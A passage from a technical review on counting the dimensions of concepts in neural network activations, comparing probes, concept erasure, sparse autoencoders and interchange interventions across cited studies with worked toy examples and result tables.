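The ceiling is also easy to reach. If we shuffle the labels at random, the class averages of a finite sample still differ slightly, and with enough inputs and entries they almost always differ in all K − 1 directions. A count based on rank alone would then give 27 dimensions for 28 randomly assigned professions. The informative counts are those clearly below the ceiling, such as the idealised week's two dimensions out of a possible six.

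In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote 324 short texts covering 18 kinds of reasoning, such as modus ponens and modular arithmetic, in six forms that included English, Python and mathematical notation. They averaged the activations for each kind of reasoning in five language models, ran PCA on the 18 averages, and kept between 1 and 17 directions. They scored each subspace by correlating the distances between texts with whether the texts shared a kind of reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.265 with one direction, 0.354 with five, 0.368 with ten and 0.374 with all 17.

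Yuan and Su conclude that the shared structure has about five to ten dimensions. The curve flattens in that range, and the first ten directions hold 85 to 87 percent of the variance between the averages, compared with 59 percent if all 17 held equal shares. But with 18 categories the sweep could not have found more than 17 dimensions, and a list of a hundred kinds of reasoning might need more than ten, so the count describes these 18 categories better than reasoning in general.

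Their comparison with ordinary PCA is more convincing. Distances between full activations depended much more on a text's form than on its reasoning. The researchers copied part of the activation for a text in one form into the model's processing of the same kind of reasoning in another form. When they copied the ten class-average directions, 90 to 96 percent of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. When they copied the ten directions of greatest overall variance, only 60 to 74 percent did. Copying ten random directions changed almost nothing, so the high figure alone doesn't prove that the class-average directions matter. But the two ten-dimensional subspaces clearly had very different contents.

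### Probes of limited rank

Another approach is to limit a probe to k readouts and see how large k must be for the probe to work. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, did this for sentence structure, using parse trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. They multiplied each word's activation by a matrix B with k rows and trained B so that, after this multiplication, the squared distance between two words matched the number of links between them in the tree. In ELMo, an early language model, and two sizes of BERT, accuracy stopped improving once k reached 64 or 128, though each activation had 768 or 1,024 entries.

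Part of that number comes from the probe's target, because the squared distance between two words has to match the number of links between them in the tree. In a chain of three words, neighbours are one link apart and the ends are two links apart. Squared distances of 1, 1 and 2 make a right-angled triangle, which doesn't fit on a line. Every link needs a direction at right angles to all the others, so a perfect match for a 50-word sentence takes 49 dimensions, however the network stores syntax. Hewitt and Manning also trained a probe to predict each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its transformed activation. That target could in principle fit on a single line.

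*The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (Hernandez and Andreas, 2021) defines the dimension of a task as the smallest k for which a probe with k readouts comes within five percentage points of the best accuracy. The probe passes its readouts to a small nonlinear network. On ELMo and BERT, telling apart 45 parts of speech took 4 to 10 dimensions, depending on the layer. Naming the grammatical relation between two words took 3 to 6, and finding which word another word depends on took 11 to 21.

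They also ran control tasks with the same label structure but arbitrary labels. The control for parts of speech needed 26 to 256 dimensions, so having 45 labels doesn't explain the low counts for real parts of speech. The controls also show that the K − 1 ceiling doesn't apply to nonlinear readers. These can need more than 44 dimensions for 45 labels, just as the sign of X₁X₂ has two labels but needs two dimensions.

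The tolerance complicates comparisons between layers. BERT's input embeddings needed four dimensions for parts of speech and its eighth layer needed seven, but the best accuracy also rose, from about 81 to 88 percent. The accuracy threshold is higher for a layer with a higher best accuracy, so a larger count doesn't necessarily mean that the layer stores the concept less compactly.

The result also depends on whether we count directions or neurons. When Hernandez and Andreas allowed the probe to use only individual neurons, it needed more than half of them to get within the same five points.

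### What a subspace contains besides the concept

A low-rank probe measures only how well the concept can be read inside a subspace. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater argue that this isn't enough, and they score a subspace on four measures, two for the concept itself and two for some other concept:

- *Retention* is the accuracy of a probe for the concept inside the subspace.
- *Leakage* is the accuracy of a probe for the concept on what remains after removing the subspace.
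- *Purity* is the error rate of a probe for the other concept inside the subspace.
- *Interference* is the error rate of a probe for the other concept on what remains.

A good subspace has high retention and purity and low leakage and interference. Naowarat and colleagues used three separate sets of data, one to estimate the subspaces, one to train the probes and one to test them. The table gives percentages for gender and profession in BERT, with each concept used as the comparison for the other. "Covariance" means the span of the cross-covariance matrix, and LEACE is the erasure method that uses an oblique projection.

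| Concept | Measure | Logistic regression | LDA | Covariance | LEACE | *Ideal value* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Retention | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| Gender | Leakage | 98.7 | 99.0 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 53.5 |
| Gender | Purity | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Gender | Interference | 25.5 | 25.3 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 25.3 |
| Profession | Retention | 77.7 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
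| Profession | Leakage | 63.8 | 63.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Profession | Purity | 13.5 | 26.6 | 0.8 | 26.6 | 46.5 |
| Profession | Interference | 0.8 | 0.8 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 0.9 |

The two equally readable subspaces for gender come from logistic regression and LEACE. For profession, too, a probe on either method's subspace does as well as a probe on the full activation. It can do slightly better, because probes with fewer inputs overfit less. But a probe still predicts profession with 63.8 percent accuracy from the part of the activation outside the logistic regression subspace, and with only 30 percent, the same as guessing, from the part outside the LEACE subspace. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a concept can have several subspaces that retain it well. This matters for earlier studies, including Hernandez and Andreas's, that described a concept's structure from one such subspace.

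In the table, LEACE matches LDA on retention and purity, and the covariance method on leakage and interference, to within 0.2 points. This is expected from the algebra, because LEACE reads the activation with the same weights as LDA, up to an invertible change, but deletes the directions along which the class averages differ, as the covariance method does. Leakage therefore falls from 99.0 to 58.6 percent when the deleted direction is the one along which activations move with gender instead of the one used to read gender.

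A network can have high leakage even if it stores the concept only once. The sheared toy network leaks after an orthogonal projection too, and with a tenth of the noise it leaks almost completely. Removing the reading direction from (s + 0.1n, 0.1n) leaves s + 0.2n along the diagonal, which almost always has the same sign as s. BERT may well store gender redundantly, but these leakage figures would be much the same if it didn't.

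Removing the LEACE subspace for gender barely affects profession, whose error rises from 25.3 to 26.5 percent, but removing the subspace for profession raises the error for gender from 0.9 to 15.1 percent. Gender has only two values, so its subspace has a single dimension, which is unlikely to contain much information about 28 professions. The profession subspace is large enough to include some of the gender information.

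In a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions, a random 28-dimensional subspace gave 84.1 percent accuracy on profession, the same as the full activation. Preserving accuracy is weak evidence for a particular subspace if a random one does equally well.

### Speaker identity from 40 to 700 dimensions

The same study then examined speech sounds, which had 39 values, and speaker identity in HuBERT, a speech model whose activations have 768 entries. Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspaces from 40 speakers and tested them on 40 others. For speech sounds, LEACE retained 82.6 percent accuracy out of a possible 87.8. For speaker identity, it retained only 48.9 percent out of 79.9, and a probe using the part of the activations outside the subspace could still identify speakers with 54.4 percent accuracy, compared with 2.7 percent for guessing.

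When the researchers estimated the subspace from the test speakers, 40 dimensions were enough for nearly ideal scores on all four measures. They then used 1,172 other speakers, which raised the K − 1 ceiling above 768 and let them vary the size of the subspace. Purity and interference here refer to errors on speech sounds.

| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
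| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| 768 (everything) | 80.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 92.1 |

Containment keeps improving up to 700 dimensions, partly because a larger subspace includes more of everything, but purity falls sharply. At 700 dimensions, a probe classifies speech sounds from the "speaker" subspace almost as well as from the full activation.

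No row is an obvious cutoff. If we apply Hernandez and Andreas's tolerance of five points to each measure, the subspace needs 300 dimensions to meet it for retention and 500 for leakage, but 40 is the largest size tested that meets it for purity. The count also depends on what "speaker identity" means. Forty dimensions can separate 40 known people, but a subspace that works for people the researchers haven't sampled seems to need hundreds.

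### One direction for concreteness, half the space for language

Two other studies reach dimension counts at opposite extremes. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) studied concreteness, meaning whether a noun refers to something physical, as "window" does in "the window was broken" but not in "a window of opportunity". At each layer of four language models, they subtracted the average activation for abstract nouns from the average for concrete ones. They then stacked these differences across layers and extracted the strongest shared directions. A single direction separated literal from figurative uses with an AUROC of about 0.90 from the middle layers onwards. Using two, three or four directions lowered the score, which Ghosh and Jiang take as further evidence that concreteness is one-dimensional.

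The decline is poor evidence for that conclusion. Ghosh and Jiang averaged the projections onto the k directions into a single score, so an irrelevant direction adds noise that a trained classifier could ignore. Averaging a readout that has an AUROC of 0.90 with an equally variable readout of pure noise lowers the AUROC to 0.82, although no information has been lost. The method also could not have found a second dimension within any layer, because two classes give only one difference of averages per layer. The extra directions describe how that difference changes from layer to layer.

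Their other tests are better evidence. On two collections of idioms, the single direction from Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of about 95 percent, compared with 98.5 and 99.2 percent for classifiers trained on whole activations. The gap was larger for metonymy, where a word stands for something related to it, such as "the city" for its government. On one collection, the direction scored 85.7 percent and the full classifier 96.3. The full classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on each collection, so the gap doesn't show how many dimensions the direction misses. The results show that one direction carries much of the distinction but don't establish that it carries all of it.

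At the other extreme, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* that language identity can take up to half of the available dimensions. They trained small BERT-style encoders on up to 100 languages and subtracted one activation from the other for every pair of translations. They then measured the effective dimension of these differences, which grew with the number of languages.

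With 7,000 languages as labels, the K − 1 ceiling is 6,999 dimensions. Bafna and colleagues prove that 30 extra dimensions are enough, even if every language must preserve the same relations between meanings and translations must stay closer together than texts with different meanings. In their construction, each language adds its own fixed offset to every text. One of the 30 dimensions is common to all the offsets and keeps them similar, and the other 29 keep them distinguishable. The proof places the offsets at random and shows that the chance of at least one pair being too close or too far apart is at most 82 percent, so a suitable arrangement must exist.

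The measured 50 percent is also larger than it would be under the usual definitions. Bafna and colleagues compute the participation ratio from singular values, where Chun and colleagues use eigenvalues. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so directions with little variance count for more. For example, the five variances 9, 4, 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 4 instead of 2.56. Their differences also include anything that changes when a particular text is translated. If each language added one fixed offset, the differences among L languages would span at most L − 1 dimensions, but a translation that shifts a text's meaning or tone adds more directions. Consistent with this, they found that the directions that separate languages overlap heavily with those that separate meanings.

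*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) selects a small set of dimensions for a language by comparing the language's average activation in the final layer with its average in an intermediate layer and keeping the K entries that differ most. The analyst chooses K, so the size of the set can't contradict the figure of 50 percent.

### Error, redundancy or different targets

More data would resolve some of these disagreements. The usual and the corrected participation ratio estimate the same quantity, so they approach each other as the sample grows. Sampling also explains part of the problem with speakers, since increasing their number from 40 to 1,172 raised retention at 40 dimensions from 48.9 to 60.9 percent. But even with unlimited data, the five variances would still give two dimensions at one threshold and four at another.

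Redundancy explains why different subspaces can work equally well, but it doesn't directly explain why the counts differ. In the BERT comparison, the labels fixed every gender subspace at one dimension, and the estimators differed only in which direction they chose. Redundancy matters more for repeated removal, because one good readout is enough to read a concept, but a removal procedure has to deal with all of them.

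The largest gaps between counts arise because the studies measured different things. Ghosh and Jiang looked for a direction that separates two groups on average, while Bafna and colleagues counted every direction in which translations differ. If Bafna and colleagues had compared the averages of two languages, they would have found exactly one dimension per layer. It would also be easy to count every direction of difference in Ghosh and Jiang's test set, which contains 500 pairs of sentences that use the same noun, once literally and once figuratively. The differences within those pairs would almost certainly span far more than one dimension, since the sentences differ in much besides concreteness.

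## Counts from sparse dictionaries

Researchers can use class averages and probes to count the dimensions only of concepts that someone has already labelled. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from unlabelled activations, so researchers also use it to look for concepts that nobody thought to label. Counting the dictionary entries that respond to a concept is an obvious way to try to measure its size.

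### From activations to latents

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The *encoder* turns an activation x into a list f of strengths, one for each latent, and the *decoder* rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = σ(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The function σ is usually a variant of ReLU, so strengths are zero or positive. Each column of W_d is the direction of one latent, and b_d is a fixed starting point to which the active latents add. Training minimises

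|x − x̂|² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty with weight λ, where S(f) is either the sum of the latents' strengths (L1) or the number of active latents (L0). TopK autoencoders have no penalty and keep only the k strongest latents on each input.

The researcher chooses the number of latents in a sparse dictionary before training it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each. An average of 35 latents were active on each token in the smallest dictionary and 44 in the largest. The number of latents active on one input therefore need not grow much with the size of the dictionary, although the number that respond to a concept across different inputs can grow much more.

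### Many latents in one plane

In the idealised week, neither of these numbers has to equal a dimension. Three different dictionaries, all using directions of length one, reconstruct the seven days exactly. The first starts from (−1, −1) and has two latents, one pointing right and one pointing up. The second starts from the centre of the circle and has four latents, pointing both ways along each axis. The third also starts from the centre and has seven latents, one pointing at each day.

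| Latents | Active latents per day | Total strength per day | Rank of the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.86 | 1.27 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 |

Seven latents give the lowest penalty under either L0 or L1. A ReLU encoder can produce these strengths. For example, if x₁ is the horizontal coordinate, ReLU(2.66x₁ − 1.66) equals one on Monday and zero on every other day. The decoder directions have rank two in every case because they all lie in the plane of the circle. This rank, unlike the number of latents, matches the dimension of the circle's linear span.

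There is no natural limit on the number of latents that can be used to represent a continuous circle. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that if fewer latents can be active at once than the feature has dimensions, the number of latents required grows without bound as the permitted error shrinks. With one active latent at a time, keeping the error on a circle below 10 percent of the radius takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 1 percent takes 315. Allowing more active latents removes the need for this growth, but extra latents can still lower the loss under an L1 penalty. If a feature is spread evenly over a sphere and the penalty is small enough, adding a suitable direction to a complete set of axes always lowers the best achievable loss. The proof of this L1 result doesn't cover TopK.

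### What covering a circle costs the rest of the dictionary

Latents that cover the weekday circle are not available for other features. Michaud and colleagues modelled this trade-off by assuming that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

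N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features. In this model, the number of latents on the weekday circle depends partly on how common all the other features are.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real dictionaries behave this way. They measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. But when they let the distance from the centre vary, as Engels and colleagues observed in real representations of weekdays, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

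The formula for the Monday latent suggests why. If every activation doubles in length, the latent should have strength 2 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday, but the formula gives 3.66 and 1.66. A fixed threshold can separate the days at only one distance from the centre. Both kinds of autoencoder in these experiments compare each latent with its own threshold. TopK instead compares latents with each other. If bₑ is zero, doubling the activation doesn't change which latent is strongest, so a TopK dictionary could probably keep covering the circle.

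### Weekdays, years and colours in Llama

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a curved concept.

| Outcome | Number of latents | How they fire | Signed cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the dimension of the linear span | All together | Near +1 |
| Shattering | Many more | Separately, each on its own region | Near −1 |
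| Dilution | Many more | In overlapping groups | Near 0 |

To compute signed cohesion, they fit a statistical model that estimates whether each pair of latents tends to fire together or to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. They then average the signs of these relationships over all pairs. For a second measure, they pick latents one at a time, each time choosing the one whose direction explains the most remaining variance, and record how well the chosen latents reconstruct the concept. If a dictionary captures a circle, two well-chosen latents should be nearly enough to reconstruct it.

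Using artificial data made from 48 known shapes, Bhalla and colleagues moved a dictionary from shattering to capture to dilution by changing only the number of latents allowed to fire. They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, most with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and tested them on concepts including weekdays, years, colours and temperature. The reconstructions kept improving as more latents were used, well beyond the number of dimensions each shape spans, which Bhalla and colleagues interpret as dilution. They averaged this result over concepts and autoencoders, so it doesn't give a count for weekdays alone.

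The type of autoencoder affected where the boundaries between latents fell. In the space around the weekday circle, TopK latents divided the points by angle, while latents trained with an L1 penalty divided them along straight lines. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that fired on years with the same final digit and others that fired on years in the same decade.

When Bhalla and colleagues matched latents between dictionaries, the individual directions agreed poorly. But on inputs from a single concept, the latents of different dictionaries arranged those inputs in much the same way. This is good evidence that the concept's shape is a property of the network, even though the number of latents covering it depends on the dictionary.

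### Splitting in larger dictionaries

In *feature splitting*, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. If splitting eventually stopped, the final latents might be the network's true units. Leask and colleagues call such units *canonical*, meaning that the set is unique and complete and that no unit in it can be broken down further.

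They tested whether the smaller dictionaries were complete by adding latents from larger ones. A latent was "novel" if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Adding novel latents usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had missed something. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding the other latents usually made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated existing ones, but replacing the existing ones with them improved it.

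Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents from the smaller ones at once, which splitting alone doesn't explain. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every combination, with two active each time. If there are nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active at a time. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "blue square" latent, although the network may represent blue and square separately. The number of latents for "blue" rises from one to three without any change in the network.

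Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents, and about four were active on each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

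This is convincing evidence that many latents in large dictionaries can be broken down further, but weaker evidence about what the parts are. The second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. It also has its own sparsity setting and dictionary size, so a different size could give different parts. Leask and colleagues accept that their methods don't identify canonical units and recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

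### Why general latents have gaps

A general latent can also fail to fire on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent fires instead, which is called *feature absorption*. For example, a latent for words starting with S may not fire on "short" if the dictionary has a separate latent for that word.

Suppose a network adds one unit along a "dog" direction for every dog, and another unit at right angles to it for labradors. With one latent for each direction, reconstructing a labrador takes two active latents with a total strength of 2. If the labrador latent instead points along the diagonal between the two directions, it can reconstruct a labrador alone, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally exact and the sparsity penalty is lower, so the dog latent becomes inactive on labradors. A linear probe could still read "dog" perfectly from one direction,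 but no single latent would be active on every dog.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves a general version of this for dictionaries with an L1 penalty. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when some other latent is also firing, so separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" cannot both follow their concepts exactly. The dictionary can instead have one latent for each breed, which is splitting, or split off only some breeds and keep a "dog" latent that fires only on the remaining dogs, which is absorption.

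Dorrell checked the condition on about 3,700 latents from a GPT-2 dictionary and found no violations among the 14 million pairs. Violations appeared when the same dictionary processed code or French and German text, which differ from its training data. The theory assumes an ideal encoder, and the condition is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

The theory also predicts whether splitting ever ends. When the penalty is very small, the smallest dictionary that reaches the lowest possible loss has one latent for each ray from the starting point on which data lie. The idealised week has seven rays, so it needs seven latents. Gupta and colleagues observed that sentences that hedge between two days move inwards along a spoke. This movement stays on the same ray, so it adds no latents. A continuous circle has infinitely many rays, so splitting would continue for as long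 as the dictionary grew.

A strong penalty can have the opposite effect. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers a general concept with k specific ones active at the same time, under an L0 penalty. Giving each specific concept a latent costs λk. Using only a shared latent costs λ plus an error of α² for each specific concept, where α measures how far it departs from the shared direction. The shared latent is cheaper when

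λ > α²k/(k − 1)

which is 2α² for two specific concepts. The same family of concepts can therefore get one latent or several depending on λ.

Larger dictionaries tend to make absorption worse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries with seven designs. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents increased absorption in every design except Matryoshka, which trains nested groups of latents.

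### Groups of latents and multi-dimensional blocks

Someone who believes that a concept has a definite dimension can measure the dimension of the subspace that a group of latents spans, instead of counting individual latents. This approach worked for the days of the week. Engels and colleagues built a weekday plane from autoencoder entries, and moving activations around it changed the model's answers.

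Finding the right groups without labels is hard. Engels and colleagues grouped latents whose decoder directions were similar. When Bhalla and colleagues tried this on latents for colours, weekdays and temperature, it failed to separate the three concepts. Measures based on which latents fire together succeeded. Their automatic method recovered temperature, colours and political bias, and found a group related to measurement error in scientific texts. They still consider grouping after training unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

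Even when a group of latents is correct, its dimension depends on a cutoff. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months in Mistral 7B. In a 4,096-dimensional space, 77 learned directions are almost certainly linearly independent, so their exact rank is 77, even though the months form a ring. To get two dimensions, an analyst has to ignore small components, as in PCA.

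The groups can also be built into the dictionary. In a *block-sparse* autoencoder, each entry is a small subspace, and the sparsity rule limits how many of these blocks are active but not how many directions an active block uses. Training therefore no longer rewards dividing a circle into arcs. Dalili and Mahdavi's version needed 8 blocks for the months, compared with 77 latents in the ordinary dictionary, and one block contained the whole ring in calendar order. In comparisons on GPT-2, their method reduced absorption but reconstructed activations less accurately.

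*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used blocks to estimate how many dimensions visual concepts have in DINOv3, a vision model. It allowed each block up to 16 dimensions and measured the *stable rank*, roughly the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. The average levelled off at about three, even when blocks were allowed many more dimensions. This is some of the better evidence for a definite count, because the estimate stopped depending on the block size the analyst chose.

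But very different shapes can have a stable rank of about three. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, Fel and colleagues found a block that represents the orientation of curves. Orientation is a single angle, so the intrinsic dimension is one. As the angle changes, though, the activation traces loops in three planes, which hold 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance. If the planes are at right angles and each plane's variance is split equally between its two dimensions, the stable rank is 1/0.295, or about 3.4, although the shape spans at least six dimensions.

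Blocks can also divide or merge concepts. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested blocks on artificial data with 64 straight and 64 curved features. On average, the best block explained 77 percent of a feature's variance. The best single latent of an ordinary autoencoder explained 36 percent, and groups formed after training explained 60 to 65 percent. When features tended to occur together, the groups explained between 41 and 59 percent, while blocks still explained 77 percent.

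But some curved features split into two nearly perpendicular parts, each in its own block, and as many as three one-dimensional features shared a block. Counting the dimensions of a single block would give too few in the first case and too many in the second. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one of ten training runs, so the splits come from training, not from the features. Giving the dictionary blocks of different sizes didn't help, because training failed to match features to blocks of the right size, even though doing so would have lowered the loss.

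Blocks are promising for finding a concept's subspace, but they don't yet count its dimensions reliably. On artificial data, Jerpelea and Ananthram used a new rule for choosing between overlapping blocks, which raised the share of curved features they recovered well from 77 to 90 percent. In their dictionaries for DINOv3 and CLIP, another vision model, most features were still spread over several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

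## Counts from interventions

Variances, probes and dictionaries describe activations but don't show how the network uses them. Researchers count the dimensions that later layers respond to by changing part of an activation and seeing how the output is affected.

### Swapping part of an activation

An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on both, replaces part of the base's activation with the matching part of the source's, and runs the later layers on the result. If the replaced part encodes only one variable, the output should change as if only that variable had changed.

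Choosing what to replace is hard. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tiny network that outputs "true" when both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94) and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). The network then adds the two hidden entries and outputs "true" if the sum is above 1.8. Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) and edit the hidden layer to change the first input to 1. The output should become "true". But if we replace the first hidden entry with its value from (1, 1), the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays "false". If we undo the rotation before the replacement and redo it afterwards, the output becomes "true".

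Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation:

1. Write a small program that solves the task, with a variable that the network might also compute.
2. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions k for that variable.
3. Rotate the base and source activations, swap k of the rotated entries, and rotate back.
4. Compare the network's output with the program's output after the same swap, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.

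If the matrix V has the k chosen directions as its columns, with length one and at right angles to each other, the new activation is

h′ = h_base + VVᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output.

The researcher chooses the number of dimensions, k, and intervention accuracy tends to rise with it. One of Geiger and colleagues' networks judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, equal or unequal. In its 16-entry first layer, accuracy was 88 percent with k = 1, 97 percent with k = 2 and 100 percent with k = 8. In a BERT model that judged whether one sentence implies another, 64, 128 and 256 dimensions gave 96, 99 and 100 percent. The variables in both cases had only two values, so these counts depend heavily on how much accuracy the researcher requires.

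A large subspace can also hold more than the variable. BERT's subspace for whether the first word implies the second split almost perfectly into two parts that stored the identities of the words. The network may have had no separate representation of the yes/no variable there.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which replaces the hand-set k with a boundary that moves during training. Rotated entries well inside the boundary get a weight near one, and the swap replaces them almost fully. Entries well outside get a weight near zero and barely change, while entries close to the boundary become a mixture of base and source. The boundary sharpens during training, and at the end every weight becomes exactly zero or one.

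One test of this method used Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of determining whether a price lay between two bounds. Swapping the variable "the price is above the lower bound" gave the right output up to 90 percent of the time. Alpaca's own accuracy on the task was 85 percent. In successful runs, each yes/no variable took up 5 to 10 percent of the space's 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400.

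The subspaces also worked on a new price range, with no loss of accuracy. In an untrained network with the same architecture, the best score was 69 percent, about what always guessing the most common answer would score, and it fell to zero on new prompts. These results are good evidence that Alpaca computes something like these variables, but much weaker evidence that the variables need hundreds of dimensions. The training objective doesn't penalize larger subspaces, so training need not find the smallest one that works.

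### An exact swap with a side effect

DAS swaps the part of an activation that lies along certain directions and keeps the part at right angles to them, which causes problems when the network doesn't store its variables at right angles. In the earlier example of sheared activations (S + N, N), a base with S = −1 and N = 0.5 has activation (−0.5, 0.5), and a source with S = 1 and N = −1 has activation (0, −1). We want to give the base the source's value of S without changing the base's N.

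| What we swap | New activation | New S | New N |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | −0.5 |
| The direction (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both dimensions | (0, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| *What we wanted* | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |

If S differs by Δ between source and base, swapping along (1, −1) adds (Δ/2)(1, −1) to the activation. This changes S by Δ, as it should, but also changes N by −Δ/2. To keep N fixed, the swap has to move the activation along (1, 0), but an orthogonal swap along that line copies S + N instead of S, so no orthogonal subspace isolates S.

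An oblique swap does, by reading S along (1, −1) and writing the difference along (1, 0), which changes the activation by (Δ, 0). This is still a rank-one edit, so S needs only one dimension.

The DAS result here depends on which outputs the researcher checks. If the later layers use only S, swapping along (1, −1) scores 100 percent and the count is one. If they also use N and the program requires N to stay the same, the score is below 100 percent whether the researcher swaps one dimension or two. A researcher could easily mistake that for evidence that the network doesn't represent S separately.

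### Answer correctness in eleven models

Cho and colleagues compared several counts of one concept's dimensions, all made on the same activations. They fed eleven language models, with between 124 million and 14 billion parameters, correct and incorrect answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. They then recorded the activation at the last token.

The supervised projection, partial least squares, picks the direction that covaries most with the label, then repeats this on what is left. A linear probe trained on the first few directions had its highest AUROC with 2 to 8, depending on the model, and did worse with more. In GPT-2, AUROC fell from 0.758 with three directions to 0.621 with 32. DAS, tested on five of the models, peaked at 1 to 5 dimensions.

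| Model | Projection, 1 direction | Projection, best | DAS, k = 1 | DAS, best | DAS, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 (3) | 0.751 | 0.762 (5) | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.750 | 0.791 (3) | 0.784 | 0.784 (1) | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.887 | 0.919 (5) | 0.943 | 0.944 (3) | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.902 (5) | 0.924 | 0.927 (3) | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.896 (5) | 0.909 | 0.916 (3) | 0.894 |

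In the same five models, removing one well-chosen direction lowered AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51, which is chance. After 32 rounds of iterative nullspace projection, AUROC was still between 0.58 and 0.75. As with gender in word vectors, the count depends on the removal method. Here it was one with the first method and more than 32 with the second.

The projection's count of 2 to 8 is hard to interpret as the number of dimensions correctness has. A linear probe for a two-valued label uses only one readout, however many directions it receives. In the sheared toy network, the projection's first direction is (1, 0), which reads s + n, and the probe needs a second direction to cancel n. The projection would therefore count two dimensions, although the single readout (1, −1) recovers s exactly. The table fits this explanation, since one DAS direction scores close to the best projection in the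 two GPT-2 models and above it in the other three. The margins are small, though, and the projection's score for Qwen2-7B varies by about 0.03 between two of Cho and colleagues' protocols.

Cho and colleagues rightly argue that of their three causal tests, only DAS puts a bound on the number of dimensions. The steering and removal tests each used a single direction, so they couldn't have detected a second one. But they base their bound of five on where the DAS scores peak, which is a poor way to set a bound.

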